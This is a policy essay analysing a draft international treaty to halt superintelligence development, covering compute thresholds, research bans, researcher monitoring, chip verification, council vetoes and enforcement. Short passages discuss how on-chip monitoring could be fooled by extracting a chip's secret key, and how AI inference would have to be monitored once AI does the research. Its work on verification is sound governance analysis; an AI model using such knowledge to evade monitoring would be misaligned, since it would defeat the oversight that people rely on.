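A fixed limit on cluster size becomes weaker every year because of algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues put this progress at about 3× a year, so the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. They infer that the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor has to shrink at the same rate for the treaty to keep giving the same assurance. That threshold would fall from 16 H100-equivalents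 to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two.

The limit reaches a cluster of c H100-equivalents after ln(16/c) / ln(r) years, where r is the yearly rate of progress. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so c is between 1/10 and 1/3 for an ordinary PC.

| Yearly rate of progress | Years until the limit reaches one H100 | Years until it reaches an ordinary PC |
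|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4.0 | 5.6 to 7.3 |
| 3× | 2.5 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| 6× | 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| 10× | 1.2 | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| 50× | 0.7 | 1.0 to 1.3 |

By these figures, a PC in four years could train what 16 H100s can train today. Scher and colleagues think that this much training probably poses minimal risk, so the figures don't mean that somebody could build a superintelligence at home by then. Home computers would become dangerous only once further progress had used up the safety margin in the original limit, and nobody knows how large that margin is.

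The limits on training runs become less effective in the same way. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, in about four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the present legal maximum, can achieve today. At 10× a year, this would take two years. The Technical Body could respond by lowering the limits, and each reduction would bring more machines and more people under inspection.

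Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size would lower the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about 2, possibly with little warning.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5× a year over the past six decades. The limit would stay the same because it is set by computing capacity, not price, but more people would be able to afford machines above it.

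### How fast the limit falls

The figure of 3× a year is near the low end of recent estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3×, based on the falling price of running openly available models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares that estimate with two similar figures, including a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×, based on a 2024 study, and *From AGI to ASI* cites a 2025 estimate of about 6×.

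Two estimates based on newer models are much higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of about 10× a year in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho put an 80 per cent chance on the true value being between 2× and 50×, and found published estimates ranging from 1.1× to 300×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, bases its figure on the models that used the least computation to reach each level of capability. At 60×, the computation needed halves every two months, and the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single H100 in about eight months to keep up.

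The estimates differ so widely because the data are poor. Researchers need to know how much computation went into each model, how capable it is and when it came out, but companies often keep the amount of computation secret, and models soon reach the top score on the tests used to compare them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its main results with a common method, which is to look for models that match an older model's capability with less computation. Few models qualify, and Ho notes that this kind of line-fitting has occasionally produced absurd rates such as 30,000× a year. He also reports an argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of his own papers found. None of the estimates he collected fully captures post-training, which has become a large part of AI development.

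A halt might also change the rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. Extended to 10²³ FLOP, the trend gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If progress works like this, a ban on larger runs would also stop much of it, and small hidden clusters would gain less than the headline figures suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the trend from there to 10²³ is extrapolated.

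Ho thinks better training data also explains much of the progress. Small clusters could benefit from this more easily. One method, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training computation. People who broke a halt could use powerful models that are already public as teachers, but not a dangerous superhuman model, because nobody would have built one. MIRI's 60× measures how quickly developers catch up with something others have already achieved, so it probably overstates the danger during a halt.

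Over Ho's 80 per cent range, the limit would reach ordinary PCs within one to seven years, but supporters want a halt that could last for decades. Even at 2× a year, the draft treaty's monitoring would not stay inside data centres for that long if research went on as before.

### Homes or laboratories

If algorithms keep improving, governments eventually have to monitor home computers or accept that the halt will weaken. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring homes, which they doubt is possible and call "certainly not morally desirable." *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, excludes consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors from its analysis and leaves to later research whether people could use them to break the rules.

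The draft treaty tries to avoid the choice by stopping the progress itself. Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for spreading training over many sites, or for evading the limits in other ways
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The Technical Body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that researchers may do it under supervision. Member states would have to prevent people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on narrow uses would remain legal. The restrictions could later extend to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, if these looked likely to lead to superintelligence.

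*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt has to cover computing power, algorithms and data together, since progress in one can cancel a restriction on another. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they accept it because they see no other way to keep chip monitoring useful.

Even an imperfect ban could make a large difference. If it slowed progress from 3× to 1.2× a year, the limit would take about 15 years to reach a single H100 and 21 to 28 years to reach an ordinary PC. Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue despite the ban, which is one reason they want the Technical Body to keep testing new models. A ban on large clusters would also give anyone determined to break it a strong reason to look for more efficient methods.

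This policy affects far fewer people than watching homes does, but it affects them more deeply. An inspector who counts chips learns where a company keeps its equipment, whereas an official who enforces Article VIII has to know what a researcher is working on and decide what a professor may teach.

### Keeping track of researchers

Scher and colleagues think such a ban is enforceable because few people can do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They counted 2,708 names on technical reports from six leading AI developers, and from this they estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top companies. Probably hundreds of people are critical to building frontier models, and one laboratory head they quote said he would trust fewer than 150 with a very large computing budget.

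Under Article IX, each country would set up or empower an agency that stays in touch with researchers in nearby fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, with someone from the researcher's own government present. They could also track where these people work, and place auditors inside organisations whose legal work is hard to distinguish from banned research. Whistleblowers could report violations anonymously and claim asylum abroad. The findings would go to the Executive Council, so here too the main recipients would be the two superpowers.

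Chip monitoring also helps verify the research ban. Developers of medium-sized models have to show inspectors their code, and if the code contains a technique that isn't on the approved list, somebody has probably done restricted research. This only catches people who use their discovery in a declared facility.

The number of people to watch could grow, just as the number of chips could. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main chip companies employ around a million, though Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the companies instead of their staff. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. As long as dangerous research requires a large team and a large cluster, intelligence services have a good chance of noticing it. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with common hardware might be able to develop a new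 approach to AI. Officials would have to watch a much larger part of the population to find such a group, and they might still miss it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* is, by its own description, early work on the problem, so a reliable method may not exist.

### When AI systems do the research

Interviews, employment records and offers of asylum all depend on researchers being human. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to prepare for slowing down automated AI research through international coordination. In their letter, they claimed that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that assessed the letter.

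Evidence from one company's own code suggests a smaller change so far. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed a piece of code that would normally take very high effort on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI is making the contributors more productive. The increase doesn't show that AI systems can choose research questions or carry out whole projects by themselves.

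If AI systems took over the research, counting specialists would no longer be a good way to estimate how much research was going on. A data centre might run more artificial researchers than there are human ones, and none of them would have a career to follow or a family to protect. Inspectors would have to monitor inference, which the draft treaty is meant to leave mostly alone. Slow cables that prevent training but allow inference wouldn't stop an AI from designing a better algorithm, because it would only need inference to do so.

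Scher and colleagues foresaw this. They say checking for dangerous inference is much harder than checking whether somebody is creating a new model, though they don't know how hard. As of August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter, and they wanted governments to act before that changed. If the employees' claim is right, the draft's monitoring rules are nearly out of date. Public models make this worse because people could run some of them on undeclared chips.

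Scher and Thiergart suggested two partial answers. Operators could keep a model inside one heavily guarded data centre and monitor everything it does, though this can't help with models that are already public. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse work that violates an international agreement. They thought a few years of research would probably make this possible for the systems of 2024, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

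Automated research might also turn out slower than people fear. Ho points out that automated researchers without access to large training runs could find it hard to make fast progress if the largest efficiency gains appear only in such runs, though he calls the evidence for this shaky. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell writes that millions of automated researchers might still struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. Inspectors would still have to monitor inference, but both points suggest that a limit on training runs would still slow progress.

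### Could better chips narrow the monitoring?

Engineers could reduce the intrusion by building verification into the hardware. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay depends on the distance. No inspector would need to enter the building, and the owner would reveal only the general location. Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that could check the chip's memory against the job its owner declared. It could report that the job was legal without revealing anything else. The processor's casing could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

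Devices like these could give inspectors a yes or no instead of code and data, so inspectors would learn much less than under the present draft. Scher and colleagues expect that finer control would permit more uses of AI with fewer inspections, and that owners might no longer have to gather their chips in declared facilities. This is the best argument that monitoring could narrow over time.

Monitoring chips remotely depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip report a false location, and today's chips probably couldn't resist a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms strong enough to deter competent states would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then. Until those mechanisms exist, chips would have to be inspected on site or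 switched off.

Better hardware also can't solve the problem of home computers by itself. Manufacturers could put such a device into every new PC, but that would extend monitoring to every home, even if it revealed very little about each one. Older PCs would remain unmonitored.

An enforcer that collects less information doesn't necessarily have less control. The draft permits on-chip mechanisms, including one that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. A government might prefer this to foreign inspectors in its data centres, because its secrets would be safer. But it would also give others the power to shut down much of its AI industry, and the conditions for using that power would matter more than how much data the chips sent out.

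### Which marks monitoring meets

Monitoring under the November draft doesn't meet the first mark of a singleton, a single highest decision-maker. Information goes to two rival governments as well as a central office, and both rivals keep their own means of checking it. Nor does it meet the second mark, since monitoring doesn't secure anyone against challengers. Each superpower would have to admit the other's inspectors to its most important data centres, which a supreme authority would be unlikely to tolerate. The earlier draft, in which one agency held the information, came closer to both marks.

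The fourth mark is the ability to solve global coordination problems, and monitoring provides part of that ability. Rivals who can see that the other side has stopped have less reason to race. But detecting a violation doesn't end it, and counting AI chips doesn't solve other global problems.

The answer could change on the third mark, control over major features of social life. At the start, chip monitoring would mostly affect companies, universities and governments that own expensive equipment, a much smaller power than control over taxation or territory. The research ban goes further because it gives officials a say in what people may study, teach and publish, though only in one field. If the ban held, monitoring could stay at about that level for decades. If it failed and governments still wanted the same assurance, they would have to inspect private computers or the work that AI systems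 do for people, and monitoring on that scale would meet the third mark.

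## Who decides, and who can say no

Inspectors can report violations of the halt, but somebody else has to set the limits and rule on those reports. The draft treaty gives both tasks to its Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China.

### Two members, two vetoes

The Council sets overall policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term. Under Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues, every "proactive" decision of the Council requires both members to agree, and if they can't, nothing changes. Either member, acting alone, can also veto any decision of the Technical Body.

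Other countries have no vote, but the Council may invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information. It may also admit new members, and Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to bargain over seats before joining. The researchers prefer a small Council because it can respond faster. If each member independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, two members would both support it 64 per cent of the time, but five would all support it only 33 per cent of the time.

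The vetoes also let each superpower block action against itself. Any member of the treaty can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the country concerned must let the inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's call. But the Council can call for an inspection only if both superpowers agree, and nothing in the draft stops the suspected country from voting. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. Each could also block a ruling that it had violated the treaty, which the Council has to make before it can demand chips or call for sanctions. Brazil could face up to twenty challenge inspections a year with no vote on any of them, although it could reject individual inspectors.

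The earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website proposed a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have had a seat. A yearly conference of all member states would have set overall policy and elected the other ten members to two-year terms, with seats balanced across the world's regions. Each council member would have had one vote and no veto, so eight votes could have sent inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre.

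Most countries would probably find the earlier version fairer. It was also closer to a singleton, because its council could overrule the strongest states, which the Council in the November draft cannot do.

### An emergency cut, from proposal to expiry

The Director-General can use only one power without prior agreement. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training runs, the size of cluster that governments must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

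Suppose the Technical Body tests a model that a company trained legally with 5×10²³ FLOP and finds that it can do much of an AI researcher's job. The Director-General responds by cutting the limit on training runs from 10²⁴ to 3×10²³ FLOP.

| Time | What happens | Who can block the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | The Technical Body reports its results | The Director-General, by doing nothing |
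| Day 1 | The lower limit takes effect in every member state | The United States or China, if their general veto covers emergencies |
| Days 2 to 30 | The Council debates whether to keep the lower limit | The same two, on the same condition |
| End of day 30 | The cut expires unless both Council members have approved it | The United States or China, by voting no or not voting |

The draft isn't clear about the first thirty days. Article III gives each Council member a veto over the Technical Body's decisions and makes no exception for emergencies. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that any Council member can veto the body's rapid decisions. If the veto applies in those thirty days, the Director-General can act first, but either superpower can cancel the cut the same day.

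If the veto doesn't apply until day 30, neither superpower can stop the Director-General alone during the first month, since recalling the Director-General presumably takes both of them too. The draft also doesn't forbid issuing the same cut again on day 31, so a Director-General with one superpower's support could keep the lower limit in place month after month against the other's wishes. This power would be the closest thing in the treaty to an independent world authority, and a sentence banning repeat cuts would remove it.

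A one-month cut would achieve little by itself. A company with 1,000 H100s, each performing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, needs about two weeks for a run of 5×10²³ FLOP. If the cut expired, the company could start the run on day 31 and finish it around day 45.

But either superpower could still stop that run, because any run above 10²² FLOP requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and Article IV doesn't limit their grounds for refusing. If the United States wanted to keep the cut and China let it expire, American inspectors could refuse every new run above 3×10²³ FLOP, including those in China. China could do the same to American companies, so in practice the stricter government would set the limit for new training runs.

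The stricter government has no such advantage under the rest of the treaty. The sixteen-chip limit and the boundaries of restricted research can change only if both superpowers agree, and these rules become less effective as algorithms improve. A veto that prevents either government from relaxing the halt can therefore also let it weaken. The Council would have to tighten the rules repeatedly, and either member could refuse each time, perhaps to win a concession on trade or Taiwan.

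France couldn't block the cut at any point, even if the cut stopped a French company's work. It could raise a formal concern, ask the Council to look into it, or try to persuade Washington to use its veto. The earlier draft would have given France a permanent seat on its council. After thirty days, that council would have sought consensus for 24 hours and then decided by a majority of members present. If only the minimum of ten attended, six votes could have kept the cut in place even if both superpowers objected.

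### Changing the treaty and leaving it

The Council can also amend the treaty. It must send a proposed amendment to all treaty members with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree. Other countries can recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore. The earlier draft let any treaty member propose or block an amendment.

Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. It would work well if only one of the two superpowers changed its mind, since a new American president couldn't loosen the treaty without China's agreement. But it doesn't protect smaller members from the two superpowers acting together, and those members could become bound by obligations they never accepted.

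Every three years, the Council must invite all members to a conference to review how the treaty is working. The draft gives the conference no power to change the rules, and the treaty continues whether or not members are satisfied. Three years is also a long time in AI. If algorithms improve 3× a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 27 between conferences. Scher and colleagues say the interval may have to be shorter.

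A member that objects can withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. This wording comes from older arms control treaties. The member must give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those twelve months, the other members may ensure that the departing country keeps no capacity to build superintelligence. It must place its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment under Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the remaining members may still use force if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They want to avoid a repeat of North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after which it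 built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

They also describe stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. Chips could require a licence that several governments had to keep renewing. Countries could also move their most important equipment to third states, which could seize it if its owner withdrew.

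A country that leaves the treaty is still subject to the halt. Most countries would lose their AI industry by withdrawing and gain very little. A superpower would have more options, because it would still sit on the Council during the notice period and could veto any plan for its own chips. If the United States did leave, China would be the only member of the Council unless others had joined by then, and Article III doesn't cover a Council with one member. China could then run the coalition alone, but the coalition would hardly be a singleton with China's main rival outside it.

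### One agency or two?

Bostrom's definition requires "a single decision-making agency" at the top, and two rivals who distrust each other don't look much like one. Each has its own army, intelligence services and economy. Neither can give the other orders, and the Council can't inspect a building in either country without that country's consent. If they quarrel, the Council stops making decisions.

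The Council isn't a single agency, mainly because the United States and China could each carry on alone. Their mutual veto matters less, since a veto doesn't by itself create two agencies. An American law needs the approval of both the House of Representatives and the Senate, but the United States still has one government, because neither chamber has an army or could govern if it broke with the other. If either country became too weak to resist the other, the stronger one could control the Council without any change to the draft's rules.

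When the two superpowers agree, Brazil faces a single authority that it can't outvote, and when they disagree, it still has to follow the existing rules. It benefits from their rivalry only when it wants to stop a change and one of them is willing to help. An American ally could often find such help, but a country that is close to neither power might not. To such a country, the Council resembles the "stable alliance of leading powers" on Bostrom's list, although its authority covers only AI.

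In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nobody restrains rival powers, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. He uses the term negarchy for an arrangement between a world government and a free-for-all, in which the members restrain one another firmly enough to prevent both anarchy and hierarchy. His main historical example is the American union between 1787 and the Civil War. The states had given up much of their independence, but they kept their own militias, and the federal government had no monopoly on force.

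The relationship between the United States and China under the draft treaty fits this description fairly well. Each has inspectors in the other's data centres and can refuse the other's training runs, but neither is in charge. Their relationship with everybody else is much closer to hierarchy, because they restrain countries such as France and Brazil, which have almost no means of restraining them. In the early American union, by contrast, small states had as many senators as large ones, and constitutional amendments required approval by three quarters of the states.

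The draft could move closer to Deudney's model if amendments also needed the support of, say, half of the other members. The superpowers would keep their vetoes but could no longer rewrite everyone's obligations by themselves. Decisions would be slower, however, including decisions to tighten the halt. Deudney's example ended in a civil war, so mutual restraint does not guarantee peace when members disagree about something they consider vital.

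Under a strict reading of "singleton", the Council doesn't meet the first criterion as long as each superpower can refuse the other and survive the dispute. It comes much closer on AI policy in countries without a seat. The vetoes address some critics' worry about a world ruler, but not other critics' worry about a cartel of two.

### National bans and a standards body

Other proposals would leave more of the decision with national governments. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament, drafted by the nonprofit ControlAI, to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the human authorities. The government would monitor and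 restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone build such a system.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban in the same month. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The sponsors' announcement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

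Under laws like these, Britain and the United States would each decide which AI systems are dangerous within their own borders. Their definitions differ, so a system might be illegal in one country and legal in the other, and either legislature could repeal its ban without anyone else's permission. There would be no common international decision-maker. Within the United States, however, power over AI would become more concentrated, because a single department would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and approve new systems before their release.

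Supporters don't think national bans are enough, and both bills call for international agreements. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues for ControlAI's plan, under which the United States and its allies would ban superintelligence at home and prevent and deter it everywhere else, starting with bilateral agreements. ControlAI has shown a draft bill to congressional offices of both parties.

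This approach avoids a world council, at least at first, but it doesn't necessarily spread power more widely. If the United States banned superintelligence at home and set out to prevent it abroad before reaching an agreement with China, American officials alone would decide who was building it and what to do about it. The draft treaty would at least require Chinese consent before the Council could declare a violation. Once governments negotiated an agreement, they would have to settle the same questions as MIRI's drafters, including who can change the limits and who can refuse. The veto was a central issue when governments argued over international control of nuclear weapons in 1946.

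A plan that the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues published in 2023 would spread the decision more widely. They proposed an international organisation that would set standards for AI and certify countries whose regulators enforced them, much as existing bodies do for aviation and shipping. It couldn't punish anyone itself. Member governments would enforce its judgements by refusing to buy AI products from uncertified countries or sell them specialised chips, and no council of two would stand above those governments. But the plan covers only civilian AI. A halt that left out military projects would fail by its supporters' own reasoning, so such a body could assist a halt but couldn't replace the Executive Council.

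Neither national ban has much chance of becoming law soon. The American bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The House of Commons had scheduled its next debate on the bill for 13 November, but the bill was unlikely to go much further without government backing, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

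Burnham does want an international agreement on AI. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its year leading the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester compact". The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he hopes leaders will sign it in November 2027. He spoke of keeping humans in control at every level of AI development, which is a much looser aim than a ban.

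### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

The two governments that would make up the Council have begun to talk about AI, but so far about warnings, not limits. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange in November.

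In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should also let the two countries share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met again that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, so outsiders have only Bessent's account of it.

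Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which would seem to include a treaty that let Chinese inspectors veto American training runs. His administration is trying to preserve the American lead. In the week of Bessent's remarks, it moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

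Specialists expect modest results. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents deserve a warning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved about as much as US-China relations allow.

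Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines between the two governments among the preparations that could begin immediately, and they expect a full treaty only after several stages of confidence building. The incident channel is a small step toward such a treaty. It would let either government warn the other about a serious incident, and each would still decide for itself what to do.

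## Who can compel whom

The Executive Council can rule that a country has broken the treaty, but it has no police force or army. Member states would have to enforce the ruling with what they already have, from customs officers to air forces, and some of them have far more than others.

### From a formal letter to an airstrike

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member that suspects another of cheating first writes to it, with copies to the Director-General and the Council. The suspected member must acknowledge the letter within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation isn't good enough, the complaining member can go to the Council, which may share intelligence, have the Technical Body collect documents, or call a challenge inspection.

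Once the Council has found a violation, it can order more monitoring, further restrict the country's AI work or make the country give up its chips. But it can only call for sanctions or recommend force, and each government decides for itself whether to act.

Article XII, however, lets any single member take "Protective Actions" without waiting for a recommendation. It may act against a state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. The member may hack the project, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military means. Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

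The draft limits the use of force in several ways:

- The action has to be necessary, proportionate and aimed only at stopping the development of superintelligence.
- Attackers must spare civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- They may not use the attack to take territory or resources, or to bring down a government.
- As soon as security permits, they must publish a statement that names the targets, gives reasons and sets out the conditions for stopping.
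- They must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended.

Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. The Council reviews every attack afterwards and can penalise a member that went too far.

These limits are looser than they look. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI beyond the legal limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence. A government that secretly trained a translation system with 2×10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be a target, although an attacker would still have to argue that force was necessary. The review is also unequal, because the United States could veto a ruling against its own air force, while Brazil has no veto.

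Scher and colleagues kept the deadlines short, hoping members would wait for a ruling before using force. But a government that openly expelled inspectors could move faster than the procedure. If it had 100,000 H100s, each performing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, it would pass the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, long before its first reply was due. Crossing that limit wouldn't by itself produce a superintelligence, since companies have already trained many larger models. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same chips more than nine months, which leaves time for sanctions and, if they fail, for a strike. Nobody knows how much time the enforcers would have, because the size of the run needed for superintelligence is unknown.

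The treaty could allow more time by destroying the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Their draft would instead gather the chips in known places, where other states can watch them and, if necessary, disable them.

### Three ways to defy the halt

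Suppose first that a small country outside the treaty owns 10,000 H100s, bought before the halt, and starts training. At the same speed per chip, it would need about three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. Intelligence services can probably find a data centre of that size. Treaty members would restrict the country's trade, freeze its assets and refuse to sell it more chips. If it kept training, a member could hack or bomb the data centre, and the country could do little about it.

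The coalition can do roughly as much against this country as a singleton could. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would rarely have to use that power. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and a few other powers made clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives, even a leader who thought them wrong probably wouldn't test them. This threat works less well against a small state with nuclear weapons, such as North Korea, because an attacker would have to fear retaliation. It also works less well if the state has a close ally that is a superpower and doesn't want the state bombed.

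Suppose that China runs a secret project inside a military complex and American intelligence finds it. The United States writes its letter, and five days later China answers that the building is used for something else. China then vetoes both a challenge inspection and a ruling against it, which leaves the United States with no further recourse under Article XI. The same would apply with the roles reversed.

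Article XII would still allow an American attack. China has promised not to retaliate, but a government already breaking the treaty has little reason to keep that promise, and China has nuclear weapons. Both sides know this, so the halt between them rests on mutual deterrence. Each can threaten to sabotage the other's project or to restart its own. The threat to restart is more credible, but carrying it out would end the halt.

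Whether such threats work depends on what the cheating government thinks it would gain. Let G be the gain it expects if nobody stops the project, C its loss if somebody does, and q the chance that somebody does. Cheating has a positive expected value when (1 − q)G is greater than qC, so deterrence requires q to be greater than G / (G + C). If the gain and the loss are equal, a chance of being stopped slightly above 50 per cent is enough to deter the government. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be above 90 per cent, and few intelligence services could promise that against a great power.

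If the government believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, G is negative and the government doesn't need deterring. *If Anyone Builds It* relies mainly on this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect cheating are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of death. A leader who understood the danger as they do would have no reason to cheat. They accept that some leaders might not understand it, so they want enforcement as well. Even a convinced leader might not control everyone at home. Local officials who depend on an AI company for jobs and prestige could hide its work from their own capital, and foreign intelligence agencies would struggle to distinguish this from cheating by the state.

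Automatic penalties could bind a great power more tightly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at ways for the United States to prove that it wouldn't use AI-derived weapons to strike first. The United States could place valuable assets with third parties and forfeit them if it broke its word, or accept a system that destroyed or locked key American assets as soon as it detected a first strike. Similar penalties could back a promise not to build superintelligence. No president could veto the penalty, so the arrangement would have some of a singleton's power over a superpower. The paper describes it as very unlikely today that the United States would give up so much sovereignty, and far from obvious that it should.

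In the third case, the United States and China both decide to build. They can do this without breaking the treaty, because they can amend it by themselves and raise the limit on training runs as high as they want. Other parties to the treaty could complain to the Council, but its only members are the United States and China. If the two countries left the ban in place and ignored it, Article XII would give France the right to bomb data centres in Virginia and Inner Mongolia, but France would be very unlikely to use it.

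Some smaller countries would have a little leverage. The Netherlands could stop supplying chip-making machines, and South Korea could stop supplying memory chips. This would slow the superpowers down over several years, but they could start immediately with the chips they already had. The treaty has no remedy for this case.

This case is plausible. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders may have to weigh the risk that a hidden project will succeed against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If the United States and China both suspected a third country of running such a project and couldn't find it, they might decide together that a supervised project of their own was safer than waiting.

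A singleton could stop a small state, one superpower, or both superpowers from building AI, since none of them could resist it. The treaty can stop the small state, but it can at most deter one superpower, with the other's help. If both superpowers want to build, the treaty depends entirely on their good sense.

### A coalition instead of the whole world

Critics of a halt often point to the countries that wouldn't sign. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

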